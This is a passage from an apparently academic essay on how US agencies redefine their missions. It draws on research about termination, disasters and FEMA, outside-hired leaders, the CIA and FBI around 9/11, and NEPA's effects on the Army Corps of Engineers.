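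Studies disagree on whether political opposition makes an agency more likely to be terminated. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination and that the risk rose when an agency's opponents gained power. But when Boin and colleagues added a variable for an unfriendly president, its hazard ratio was 0.42, meaning a lower risk of termination. The samples may explain some of the difference, since Boin and colleagues studied only agencies that had been independent at some point, and presidents generally have less control over those.

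An agency's survival isn't good evidence that it suits its problem, either. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, start from the idea that a new agency may defy the politicians who created it, or be loyal but incompetent. Yet closing it is irreversible, and a replacement costs money and might be no better. Politicians who are learning about an agency from occasional failures therefore have reason to wait before closing it.

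### Disasters and what Congress does about them

Disasters, like political turnover, can suddenly change an agency's situation. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. The tanker Exxon Valdez caused highly visible damage when it spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and the public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over legislation on oil spill cleanups. The effects of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were less tangible, and so were its political results.

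The number of deaths and the cost of damage only partly determine how much attention a disaster gets. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book describe a "political model" that also includes media coverage, the disaster's scope, how many people mobilize to discuss it, and the tone of discussion about existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes because, according to the slides, there is more politics around earthquakes.

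For example, congressional witnesses testifying about a specific earthquake or hurricane discussed disaster relief more than any other topic. When no specific event was under discussion, hurricane witnesses still talked mostly about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress had created in 1977 to support research on predicting earthquakes and limiting their damage. Earthquake specialists therefore had a program to discuss with Congress between disasters and could use the next earthquake to argue for it, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

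Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion in their field and that such events could lead interest groups to mobilize. Some groups tried to expand the issue, and others tried to contain it. An event can therefore mobilize both an agency's critics and people who want the agency to stay as it is.

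Birkland compared only four kinds of disaster, and they differ in many ways. Oil spills have a company to blame and nuclear accidents involve a technology that people already argued about, while hurricanes have neither. Organized specialists plausibly helped earthquakes stay on the agenda, but even with more hearings, four categories are too few to separate the effect of organization from the effects of the other differences.

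Several steps also separate congressional attention from change in an agency. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) traced policy on mitigation, the effort to reduce damage from future disasters through measures such as stricter building codes and limits on building in flood zones. In 1988 the Stafford Act offered states mitigation money equal to 10 percent of certain federal repair spending after a disaster, if they had a mitigation plan. Congress later raised the share to 15 percent and then 20 percent.

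This was real progress by the first marker of redefinition, written purpose. But from 1988 to mid-1996, mitigation spending under the program was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. Many state plans were formalities with little connection to the projects the government paid for. The money also became available only after a disaster, although experts wanted communities to prepare before one. Congress did not create a general program for earlier preparation until 2000. Birkland concludes that officials had not changed their behavior. Quick relief after a disaster earned politicians more support than spending the same money on prevention.

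Mitigation became more important within FEMA after Witt took over as director in 1993. The agency set up a mitigation directorate, and in 1997 it started Project Impact, which built local partnerships between government and business. When an earthquake struck Washington State in 2001, supporters credited the project for the relatively light damage in Seattle. But the project was still new and had been through few disasters, so there was little evidence that it worked.

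The Bush administration ended Project Impact that same year, saying it was ineffective. Some members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because Witt had started it without a congressional mandate and partly because few local supporters fought for it. After September 11, emergency managers' priorities changed so quickly that nobody could make much of a case for a similar project. The attacks were a focusing event for terrorism and drew FEMA away from the mission it had developed.

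This history suggests that the conditions are more useful together than separately. The 1988 mandate had little effect for years, and Witt changed the agency in ways that his successors could undo. A stronger mandate and more organized supporters might have protected his work. But this is one agency, and Birkland's account is closer to a case history than a statistical test.

### Agency heads hired from outside

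Witt came to FEMA after running emergency management in Arkansas. The political scientist Manuel Teodoro studied whether outsiders like Witt are generally more likely to change how an agency works. For *Bureaucratic Job Mobility and The Diffusion of Innovations* (2009), he surveyed municipal police chiefs and water utility managers in the United States. Those hired from another organization were more likely to introduce innovations favored by their profession than those promoted from within.

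The proposed explanation is that officials' career paths affect whose approval they seek. A police chief who expects to spend a whole career in one city depends mainly on the approval of people there. A chief who moves between cities has more to gain from a reputation in the wider profession, and can build one by adopting practices that other chiefs admire. Governments also differ in what they want. A city that is happy with its police department can promote a deputy, while a city that wants something new has a reason to hire from outside.

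*Contingent Professionalism* (Teodoro 2010) applies the argument to water conservation rates, which are prices designed to discourage waste. Professional networks spread such ideas, but Teodoro argues that governments are most likely to adopt them when agency heads move between employers. Agency heads hired from outside arrive with a reputation for innovation and a mandate to innovate. This mandate is an understanding with the people who hired them, which is weaker than a statutory duty.

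The same understanding may affect how agency heads deal with politicians. Teodoro (2013), in *Executive job formation and political behaviour*, compared three very different types of agencies and found that heads hired from outside interacted with their elected officials more often. This contact could help an outsider win support for a new mission. But the pattern could also arise because elected officials hired outsiders to carry out changes they already wanted.

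This possibility makes it hard to tell how much the outsider contributes to innovation. Suppose a city council decides to reform its police and hires a reform-minded chief from another state, who then introduces a new practice. The survey records an outside hire and an innovation, but the council might have got the same result by ordering a local deputy to introduce the practice. This is consistent with Teodoro's theory, in which innovation happens when a government's demand for it meets a supply of mobile administrators. A cleaner test would compare cities that hired the outsider they wanted with cities that had to promote from within because their preferred outsider turned them down.

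The results also concern people at the top of local agencies, so they don't show what happens if an agency hires outside professionals for junior or middle-ranking jobs, where the new hires may have no power over what counts as a success. And a new water price or policing method can fit within an agency's existing mission. A utility that charges more for heavy use still supplies water, although its staff could eventually come to see conservation as part of their mission.

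Outsiders in these studies mostly brought practices that their professions already valued. When no profession yet knows how to handle a problem, outside hires may be willing to change an agency but have no established practice to introduce.

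## Case histories before and after a shock: the CIA and the FBI

The histories of two American agencies help explain how an agency's staff come to treat a new problem as their own, or why they don't. Statistics on many agencies cannot show this. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad, and the FBI investigates federal crimes at home. Terrorism was a minor subject for both during the Cold War, but in the 1990s their leaders declared it a top priority. On September 11, 2001, hijackers from the terrorist group al Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Researchers can therefore compare what both agencies did about terrorism before and after a very large shock.

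### A decade of reform proposals

*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) examines the years before the September 11 attacks, using public documents and interviews with 75 current and former officials. Zegart distinguishes adaptation from change. Every agency changes something each year, so a long list of new programs is weak evidence of adaptation. An agency adapts when its changes are large, or add up to a large change, and improve its fit with its surroundings. This is close to mission redefinition, although an agency could also adapt by finding a much better way to do its old job.

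To avoid judging officials with hindsight, Zegart looked at what they knew and wanted at the time. They knew about the threat. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies as director of central intelligence, wrote in a December 1998 memo that they were at war with al Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. Between 1991 and 2001, commissions, think tanks and government bodies also published twelve unclassified studies with 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies, including the FBI. The table shows what had happened to those recommendations by the time of the attacks.

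| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successes were only recommendations for further study. The twelve studies were surprisingly consistent. About 84 percent of their recommendations concerned weak coordination, poor personnel practices and information sharing, unclear priorities, or a shortage of human sources. Investigators found the same problems after the attacks.

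The tally gives a small procedural fix the same weight as a restructuring of the whole system, and it has no comparison figure for how often agencies in other fields follow such advice. Commissions in other fields also make recommendations that nobody adopts. Many of these reforms also needed a decision by Congress or the president. For example, Tenet controlled less than 20 percent of the intelligence budget and had no authority to take control of the rest. The 79 percent therefore reflects inaction across the government, only part of which was the agencies' own resistance.

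### Leaders, money and smaller shocks before 2001

Louis Freeh, the FBI's director from 1993 to 2001, declared terrorism a priority in 1998 and created a Counterterrorism Division in 1999. During his tenure the bureau tripled its counterterrorism budget and doubled the number of agents on terrorism cases. In 2000 he started a program called MAXCAP 05. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Counterterrorism in the Past and Present*, it required each of the 56 field offices to rate the strengths and weaknesses of its counterterrorism work as red, yellow or green, so that managers could move people to fill the gaps.

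The FBI had started from a low base, so only six percent of its staff were working on counterterrorism even in September 2001. New agents still got more vacation time than counterterrorism training. Weeks before the attacks, a classified internal review gave every field office a failing grade.

Tenet had similar trouble at the CIA. He tried and failed to expand its Counterterrorist Center dramatically, and on September 11 only five analysts there were working on bin Laden. He also ruled that intelligence officers must serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks, but every agency, including the CIA, ignored the rule.

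Focusing events also occurred in the 1990s. In 1993 a truck bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people and injured about 1,000. In August 1998 al Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, killing 224. The FBI responded by creating a bin Laden unit at headquarters and putting him on its Ten Most Wanted list. Both steps fitted easily into a police agency's work. So neither a focusing event nor a leader with a growing budget was enough to redefine the FBI's mission, at least at this scale.

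### Culture, promotion and structure

Zegart attributes the agencies' poor performance to culture, promotion incentives and structure. FBI agents took pride in searching houses and making arrests, and had little respect for desk work. One official summed up the attitude as "real men don't type". Some agents kept case files in shoeboxes instead of entering them in a computer, and the bureau's systems could not find the phrase "flight training school" in its files.

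Promotion practices discouraged cooperation between agencies. Officials advanced by staying inside their own agency, so ambitious officers had little reason to spend two years in another one, even if the contacts would be useful. When agencies did fill exchange posts, they often sent mediocre people.

Nobody in this structure had the power to move resources to the most important problems. Forty-six agencies shared counterterrorism work without a common strategy or budget. The FBI's field offices were semi-autonomous. *Offical Describes FBI Change* (Tierney, 2005) reports that the bureau's deputy director, John Pistole, later told business students that this was not a good business model.

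The case of the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar shows how routines can matter more than declared priorities. In January 2000 the CIA watched him attend an al Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. Through their usual work of collecting information, officers learned his full name, his passport number and that he had a U.S. visa. But they did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001, when he was already in the country. For forty years the CIA had spied on the Soviet Union and had seldom needed to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States, so it had no training program or settled procedure for doing so. One employee told congressional investigators that he thought it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to add such names.

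Zegart also gives three reasons why these weaknesses lasted even though so many people knew about them. Staff become attached to their routines, as structural inertia theory predicts. Politicians and officials often have more to lose than to gain from reform, and opponents have many chances to block a bill in American government, which is close to Moe's argument.

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief under Presidents Clinton and Bush, put more weight on leadership. He argued that daily high-level meetings in December 1999 had made the agencies share information, and that similar meetings in the summer of 2001 might have done so again. Zegart replies that the crucial break in 1999 came from Diana Dean, a customs inspector in Washington State who stopped a nervous driver and found explosives in his car. Her agency was not on heightened alert, and the 9/11 Commission concluded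 that the alarm in the capital had played no role in the arrest. This weakens Clarke's example, but meetings might still have helped in 2001, when FBI agents in Phoenix and Minneapolis had already raised suspicions about flight students.

### Objections to the story of failed adaptation

The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long criticized an earlier version of the argument, *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (Zegart, 2005). In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006), they object that Zegart assumes new threats require reorganization and prefers centralization whatever the circumstances. They also argue that the agencies gave accurate strategic warning of the threat and good tactical warning of the attacks, so September 11 was a national failure rather than an intelligence failure.

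The point about warning is partly right, and Zegart's own book contains much of the evidence for it. But it cannot explain what happened with al-Mihdhar, because the CIA could have passed on his name without any action by a president or legislator. The objection to her assumptions is harder to answer, because counting unadopted recommendations as failures makes sense only if the recommendations were good. One of the twelve studies proposed taking all analysis away from the CIA and raised the possibility of replacing its clandestine service with a new one, and nobody knows whether those changes would have helped.

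According to *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind*, the 9/11 Commission also differed from Zegart by emphasizing a wider failure of government and society to respond to warnings, which it called a failure of imagination. Pillar (2021), in *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer*, rejects that explanation too, because people had already imagined, and even attempted, using hijacked aircraft as weapons. He argues that the difficulty was finding out which of many imaginable attacks somebody was planning.

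### A counterterrorism center without a shock

Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, argues that the center's creation shows an agency can reform without outside pressure. In 1986 CIA officials decided that terrorism, which crosses national borders, needed new methods. They formed the center by bringing together people with different skills from different offices and agencies, despite considerable bureaucratic resistance. The center later set up a unit to study bin Laden, well before the public had heard of him. By early 2001, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment ranked international terrorism, and bin Laden's group in particular, as the leading threat to national security.

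Pillar had worked at the center and may be biased in its favor. His claim that there was no outside pressure also depends on what counts as pressure. Terrorists had attacked Americans several times in the years before 1986, including the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut. Even if nobody ordered the CIA to act, its officials knew that terrorism had become a serious political issue.

Still, the center is good evidence that officials can build a specialized capability early. It gathered experts and kept its funding when the CIA cut other programs. It is weaker evidence that the CIA redefined its mission, because the rest of the agency changed much less. Robert Baer, a veteran CIA officer, told Zegart that even after the embassy bombings the agency had no case officer who spoke Pashto, a major language of Afghanistan, where al Qaeda was based.

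A small center also could not expand instantly after a shock. After September 11, the CIA moved many people from unrelated subjects to counterterrorism. Pillar recalls that they began getting in each other's way, while coverage of other subjects suffered.

### Mueller's first years at the FBI

Robert Mueller became director of the FBI on September 4, 2001. In *Agent of Change*, the former FBI official Perkins (2016) recalls that within days of the September 11 attacks, President Bush asked Mueller what the bureau was doing to prevent the next attack. The question was awkward because the bureau's agents mostly investigated crimes that had already happened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations* (2014), Mueller soon told the heads of the field offices that they had a single set of priorities: "Stop the next attack".

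Congress changed the law almost as quickly. Before the attacks, the government could use the surveillance powers of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only if collecting foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Justice Department lawyers had turned this into a policy, known as "the Wall", that limited contact between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required only that intelligence be "a significant purpose", so the two groups could work together.

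In November 2001 Mueller announced a plan to shift headquarters toward counterterrorism, and in May 2002 he extended the overhaul to the field (Government Executive, *FBI chief struggling to turn rhetoric into action*). He moved control of terrorism cases to Washington, reassigned agents and formed teams of specialists to help local offices. *FBI Reorganization* (2002), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit agency, called the initial steps encouraging but said the bureau needed a broad transformation. Mueller was unhappy with the pace, and in December 2002 he sent out a memo complaining of "bureaucratic intransigence".

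Mueller had reason to hurry, because critics wanted to give domestic intelligence to a separate agency modeled on Britain's MI5. The 9/11 Commission considered that option, along with a new agency inside the Department of Homeland Security and a larger role for the CIA. Mueller argued that separating intelligence from law enforcement would be a grave mistake. In June 2004, shortly before the commission reported, he endorsed a proposal for an intelligence directorate within the FBI. The commission recommended something similar, and Congress wrote the directorate into law that December.

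Mueller had conceded some of what the critics wanted and kept the FBI intact, as Ansell and colleagues would expect of a capable leader in a strong institution. *How Security Agencies Control Change* (Roberts, 2009) gives a less flattering account, in which the FBI used its autonomy to resist becoming a counterterrorism agency as fully as politicians asked, because its officials were thinking of its long-term responsibilities.

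### Money and staff

The FBI's budget grew by 68 percent from fiscal year 2000 to fiscal year 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform Implementation at the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The table shows later measures of growth from the Service's 2014 study. The figures for agents are estimates that Mueller gave Congress in April 2011.

| Measure | Before or just after the attacks | Later |
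|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 14,000 (2011) |
| Share of agents on national security | 30% | 50% (2011) |
| Intelligence analysts | About 1,100 (October 2001) | More than 3,000 (September 2011) |
| Joint terrorism task forces with other agencies | 26 (1999) | More than 100 (January 2014) |

The 30 percent figure for national security is compatible with the six percent figure for counterterrorism, because national security also includes work such as catching foreign spies, and the six percent is a share of all personnel.

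Mueller's estimates imply that the number of agents on national security rose from about 3,000 to 7,000, while about 7,000 worked on criminal cases both before and after. Mueller took agents from criminal work at first, and *FBI Transformation*, a later testimony to Congress, covered the effect on drug cases. But new money seems to have paid for the new mission without a lasting cut in the old one. An agency whose budget does not grow would face a much harder choice between the two.

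Mueller kept that money coming partly through persuasion. Raffaelli, Zuzul and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome and process frames*, studied how he won support over twelve years from the members of Congress who oversaw the bureau's budget. An earlier abstract by Raffaelli and colleagues lists the evidence as 166 of his appearances before Congress and 138 interviews with FBI personnel, including Mueller. The researchers found that he first stressed a break with the past, then the balance between counterterrorism and law enforcement, and finally the integration of the two. He also moved from talking about what the FBI should achieve to how it should work. They argue that the order mattered because early promises about results addressed the immediate alarm, while the tension between the two missions took longer to resolve.

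This helps explain how a leader can protect a new mission from budget cuts. But the study covers one director, in a period when few legislators wanted to vote against counterterrorism, so it cannot show that a less skillful speaker would have received less money.

### What counted as a case

By early 2005, FBI agents opened every counterterrorism investigation as an intelligence case instead of a criminal one. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Transforming the FBI* (2005), which a panel of outside experts wrote for Congress and the bureau, describes this as a policy backed by a new classification system. The change is one of the clearest signs of redefinition because it let agents officially work on cases that did not begin with a crime.

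The way agents earned credit changed more slowly. Headquarters had proposed judging counterterrorism agents by the sources they developed and the quality of the information those sources provided, but field staff generally could not name any criteria when the panel asked how these agents were evaluated. Meanwhile, the FBI publicized its 500 open cases on al Qaeda. A former senior official told Government Executive that the number of al Qaeda cells penetrated, or attacks prevented, would be a better measure of success. This is the problem Biber described, in which officials favor goals that are easy to count.

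The new mission also affected decisions. In 2008 the attorney general revised the FBI's guidelines to give agents more freedom to investigate without evidence of a past or future crime, a change that would have been unlikely under the old mission. It worried civil liberties groups, with reason. From 2003 to 2006, one headquarters unit had used 722 emergency letters to obtain records on about 4,400 telephone numbers, bypassing the usual legal process. None of the letters described the emergency, and in some cases there wasn't one. The FBI's general counsel blamed a misunderstanding of the law and the intense pace of work after the attacks, but whatever the reason, agents had adopted the new purpose faster than the safeguards that went with it.

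### Outsiders and analysts

Preventing attacks requires people who can piece together information that may not relate to any crime. Before September 11 the FBI had few of them, and Zegart reports that the bureau had found the vast majority of its intelligence analysts unqualified for their jobs. Mueller borrowed 25 analysts from the CIA and started a training course based on the CIA's. In April 2003 he hired Maureen Baginski to lead the FBI's intelligence work. She had spent 25 years at the National Security Agency, the government's electronic eavesdropping agency. In 2005 Philip Mudd, a senior counterterrorism official at the CIA, became deputy head of the FBI's new National Security Branch.

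Baginski brought an established professional method. She had staff draw up intelligence "requirements", which were lists of what the bureau needed to find out about terrorism. This was an unfamiliar starting point for agents used to collecting evidence for a trial. Her proposed directorate would set policy and manage analysts' careers, but agents kept control of field operations, so Baginski had less authority than the agency heads in Teodoro's studies.

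Analysts' standing improved slowly. When 9/11 Commission staff visited field offices in the fall of 2003, many analysts said they had little time for analysis because supervisors gave them menial tasks. Supervisors also pulled people off counterterrorism to work on criminal cases. Mueller sensibly created a director's award for intelligence analysis, but an award does less for an analyst's standing than a post with authority over agents.

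Recruitment was difficult too. The FBI aimed to hire 787 more analysts in fiscal year 2004 but was on course to reach only 39 percent of that goal, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train, and Retain Intelligence Analysts* (2005). In August 2004 the FBI cited 460 additional analysts, but data that Roberts collected show an increase of only 151 "intelligence" employees between fiscal year 2001 and early 2004. Different dates and job categories may account for some of the gap.

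John MacGaffin, a CIA veteran who had advised the FBI, thought the bureau was hiring for the wrong structure. He thought agents still regarded intelligence as something they picked up while investigating a case. He wanted a separate career service whose field collectors would spend their working lives trying to understand terrorists' plans and would not care about convictions. Mueller wanted everyone to go through the same training and work on both intelligence and criminal investigations. That made the new specialists less isolated, but it also meant that most of the people collecting intelligence had joined an organization that admired detectives most.

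### Unfinished work after five and ten years

Technology was the least successful part of Mueller's program, although he had declared it urgent more clearly than any other part. In February 2005 he told Congress that a $170 million project to replace paper files with an electronic system was two years late and did not work. A Justice Department review found that the FBI had never developed the skills or management to run such a project. Zegart considers this strong evidence against relying on leaders, since Mueller had credibility inside the bureau, support in Congress and the White House, and a national emergency to justify his demands. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Transforming the FBI* (2006), Mueller created a post in July 2006 for a chief management officer to oversee personnel, budget and technology, a month after a panel advised him on these functions.

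Ten years after the attacks, the FBI's *Strategic Shifts* set out where the bureau's leaders wanted it to be in three to five years. Its mission was to go "from law enforcement to national security and law enforcement", its focus from cases to threats, and its measures of success from activity to impact. In the accompanying chart, the FBI (2011) also planned to value people by their contribution instead of their role. Plans like this often exaggerate the faults of the present to make the future look better. Even so, senior officials still listed the mission and the definition of success as unfinished after a decade of money and political support.

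The word "and" in the mission statement shows that the FBI added a second purpose to its first. By Mueller's figures, it eventually assigned equal numbers of agents to the two. By most of the markers the FBI did redefine its mission, but only partly, and the oldest part of the organization kept much of its size and prestige.

Later events tested how durable the FBI's shift to counterterrorism was. The R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 4* reports that in October 2025 about a quarter of the bureau's roughly 13,000 agents, and 40 percent of those in the largest field offices, were spending at least half their time on immigration enforcement. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report sharply critical of the Trump administration, accuses it of diverting counterterrorism resources from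 lethal threats to the president's political opponents. The reassignments show that an administration can move thousands of agents to a new task by order, much as Mueller did, but they do not prove that agents stopped regarding terrorism as central to their work.

### Separating the shock from the leader, the money and the law

Mueller told an audience at the Kellogg School of Management (2010) that the FBI changed because "there were no other options". He may be right, but the shock came with a new director, a rapidly growing budget and new legal powers, all within a few months. The FBI's history after 2001 cannot show how much each contributed, or whether the bureau would have changed without one of them.

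Freeh had already made terrorism a formal priority in the 1990s and put more money into it, with modest results. The much larger shock of the attacks probably caused the later change, either directly or through the money and laws that followed. Outside hiring cannot explain the first reassignments of agents, because Baginski arrived nineteen months after the attacks. Congress also created the intelligence directorate by statute only after Mueller had begun building one, which resembles Carpenter's sequence of work first and mandate later.

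The CIA experienced the same shock under a director who had been in charge beforehand. Slade Gorton, a member of the 9/11 Commission, told Government Executive that the commission saw far more change at the FBI. Mueller, the FBI's new director, had no past failures to defend and may have found it easier to admit that the bureau had to change. But the CIA already had a counterterrorism center and needed to change less. Mueller also cooperated eagerly with the commission, while the CIA resisted some of its requests, which could have affected the members' impressions.

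A third comparison is between parts of the FBI's own program, which all had the same shock, director and political support. Mueller reassigned agents within months, and within about three years every terrorism investigation began as an intelligence case. Yet field staff still could not say what made a good counterterrorism agent, and the computer system had failed. The changes Mueller could order happened quickly, but those that required new skills, or a change in whom agents respected, were still unfinished in 2011.

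## Comparisons between agencies given new legal duties or new professions

So much changed at the FBI at once that its case cannot show what a new law does by itself. The National Environmental Policy Act allows a cleaner comparison. President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970, and it gave every federal agency the same duty to consider how its actions would affect the environment, whether the agency built dams, managed forests or paid for highways. If the agencies responded differently, the wording of the law cannot fully explain why.

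### How a required document could change an agency

The Act's sponsors expected agencies to ignore a declaration of policy alone, so they added a provision intended to force action. It requires officials to write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives for all "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The Act does not tell them which alternative to choose, so an agency can disclose that a dam will destroy a salmon run and still build it.

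Taylor (1984), in *Making Bureaucracies Think*, explained how this paperwork could still affect what an agency builds. The book examines the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbors, and the Forest Service, which manages the national forests. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Officials publish a draft statement, and other agencies and the public comment on it.
2. Opponents who find the statement inadequate can sue, and a judge can stop the project until the agency corrects it.
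3. To write statements that will survive in court, the agency hires biologists, planners and other specialists.
4. The specialists point out problems while a project is still on paper, and engineers change the design to avoid a public fight.

An agency's specialists get much of their influence from critics outside it. An engineer can easily overrule a biologist whose warnings nobody else will read, but has to be more careful if those warnings could appear in a lawsuit.

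Specialists may also bring different values. Biber's Legal Planet post *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of a dam-building agency that must study how its projects affect fish. The fisheries scientists it hires probably care more about fish than its civil engineers do, and over time they may change the whole agency's priorities.

Agencies can also respond by avoiding the full statement. Biber cites the legal scholar Brad Karkkainen's point that officials have a strong incentive to design projects that don't require one. This can help the environment if they make projects less damaging, but they may also give up useful work, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk. Full statements are fairly rare. Bear, a former general counsel of the White House council that oversees the Act, told a House committee that about 85 agencies prepared 397 draft and final statements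 in 2012.

### The Corps and the Soil Conservation Service

*Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews 1985), first published in the 1970s, compared the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. Both agencies built dams and dug channels, and both justified these projects by their economic benefits. The Corps was an engineering agency with about 30,000 staff. The Soil Conservation Service existed to protect farmland, and its water program had about a tenth of the Corps' budget. Andrews found that the Corps welcomed the Act and the Soil Conservation Service resisted it, the opposite of what one might expect from their missions.

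Corps leaders treated the Act as permission to do something new. They sent field offices detailed instructions within months and asked Congress for money and staff to carry them out. Their director of civil works told a House committee that in earlier studies "economic development and the benefit-cost ratio were the be-all-and-end-all".

The Soil Conservation Service said the Act "reinforces the mission of the Soil Conservation Service", and for at least two years it requested no new money or people. This was a clear and understandable case of absorption, because officials saw the new duty as something they already did. But they admitted having little experience with water quality, wetlands or the effects of their channels on fish. The Act's purpose resembled their own, which seems to have made the difference easier to overlook.

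The table shows Andrews's figures for the first two years. The last two rows come from a survey of field officials in late 1971.

| | Corps of Engineers | Soil Conservation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of projects when the Act passed | 1,000 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Impact statements by the end of 1971 | 435 | 87 |
| First lawsuits under the Act | Six within eight months | One in late 1971 |
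| Authorized projects that the Act affected in substance | 6% | About 6% |
| Share of those effects that were only postponements | More than 60% | About two-thirds |

The Corps wrote five times as many statements, yet the Act affected about the same share of each agency's projects, mostly by delaying them. Many of the Corps' statements were superficial, and headquarters often passed them along instead of returning them for improvement. However, two years may have been too short a test, because engineers had planned most of these projects before the Act, when there were no biologists to consult.

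The agencies differed more by 1974. For three projects, the Corps had proposed buying flood-plain land and building nothing on it. It had also started an urban water studies program that grew from five pilots to more than 26 cities within a year and used more than a third of its study budget. The Soil Conservation Service's water program had hardly changed, and officials boasted to Congress that they were setting construction records.

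Andrews attributes most of the difference to outside pressure. Environmental groups saw the Corps as a symbol of everything they opposed, and by the end of 1971 the Corps had lost at least eight lawsuits under the Act. The Soil Conservation Service was less visible, and powerful members of Congress protected it.

Only 27 percent of the Corps districts that replied to the survey had faced a lawsuit, but they accounted for 55 percent of the projects that the Corps canceled, postponed or significantly changed because of the Act. They averaged more than three times as many such projects per district as the others. Every canceled project was in a district that opponents had sued.

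These figures do not prove that lawsuits caused the changes, because opponents presumably sued over the most damaging projects, which the Corps might have changed anyway. But the districts they sued also reported putting 11 percent more effort into statements for uncontroversial projects. This suggests that fear of losing in court affected how officials worked in general.

The Soil Conservation Service eventually changed its position too. It lost its first case in 1972, and the traditionalist who ran its watershed program retired. By 1974 its guidelines gave environmental quality the same weight as its other goals, and it was planning ecological training for more than 400 staff. The court defeat and the change of leader came close together, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

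### Four tests of change at the Corps

Mazmanian and Nienaber (1979), in *Can Organizations Change?*, judged the Corps by whether it had set new goals, reorganized and hired new kinds of people, produced different projects, and opened its decisions to the public. Three of these four tests resemble markers of mission redefinition, though none covers who was promoted.

Mazmanian and Nienaber thought the Corps had done well on goals and organization, but they were less sure about its openness. Its leaders had called for environmental awareness and public participation, sometimes before the Act's overseers required it. It had hired people who were not engineers and created an advisory board of planners and environmental professionals. They also found that officials had delayed or modified many projects from 1973 to 1978 because of the Act, and that the Corps had taken on new work in wastewater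 and recreation.

*Future Infrastructure Responsibilities* (Johnson 1991) summarizes case studies of the Army Corps of Engineers that help explain why openness was the hardest test. Near San Francisco, the Corps worked with residents and environmental groups on a flood control plan that everyone supported, and the project won approval in 1976. Along the Missouri River, state and local governments abandoned a levee after years of public meetings. Around Cleveland, the Corps held more than sixty meetings about cleaning wastewater by spraying it on land outside the local watershed. People who lived near that land were disgusted by the idea of taking another community's waste, and political leaders chose the least effective plan because it was the least controversial.

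The public may have seen the abandoned levee as a success, but for an agency whose staff took pride in building things, it meant years of wasted design work. Mazmanian and Nienaber found that the Corps became less enthusiastic about open planning after 1974, once officials realized that it did not guarantee agreement. Officials had adopted it partly to get projects approved, so their support depended on whether it did that.

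### The limits of the Corps' change

Two decades later, Glennon and Thorson concluded in *Federal Environmental Restoration Initiatives* that the Corps had begun to change. Their evidence included the work of a committee led by a Corps general, Gerald Galloway, after the Mississippi floods of 1993. The committee recommended restoring wetlands and limiting construction in flood plains, and it put avoiding flood hazards ahead of the levees and dams the Corps was known for.

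Other evidence shows that the old mission of the Army Corps of Engineers remained strong. In 2000 a Corps economist, Donald Sweeney, accused his superiors of manipulating a study to justify spending more than $1 billion on new locks on the upper Mississippi. The Army's inspector general investigated and found an institutional bias toward large projects. Sweeney had his own professional standards, but his superiors could take him off the study when they disliked his answer.

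Local offices also changed slowly. A 1986 law required states and local governments to pay part of the cost of Corps projects, which gave them a reason to reject wasteful ones. Headquarters responded with stricter control of costs and schedules, and *Changing the Way the District Does Business*, a history of the Corps' office in Portland, Oregon, describes years of resistance. At one planning meeting a participant asked, "Why should we worry about the cost of doing business?" The Portland office created an environmental resources branch in 1999, and the office's commander, Colonel Randall Butler, said it still needed to hire people with environmental skills that dam builders lacked.

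In 2007 Congress ordered further reforms, including independent review of the Corps' plans and better compensation for the habitat its projects destroyed. Legal Planet's *Can You Teach an Old Corps New Tricks?* quotes a 2009 letter in which lawmakers complained to the Army that, although three of the most important reforms had taken effect immediately, "almost two years later, little progress has been made". Legislators often expect results unreasonably fast, and two years is a short time to set up a new system of review, but these were specific legal duties, and the Corps had been under pressure since its levees failed in New Orleans in 2005.

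Congress was part of the problem, because its members like to bring water projects home to their voters. At Elk Creek in Oregon, the Corps moved away from its old mission before some of the politicians who funded it did. It had decided that a planned dam was no longer worth building, since two others in the same river basin already provided flood protection. In 1986 Senator Mark Hatfield, who chaired the committee that controls federal spending, got $15 million to start it anyway. A lawsuit under the Act stopped construction when the dam was about a third of its planned height, and in 2008 the Corps cut a notch through it to let salmon pass.

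### The Bureau of Reclamation

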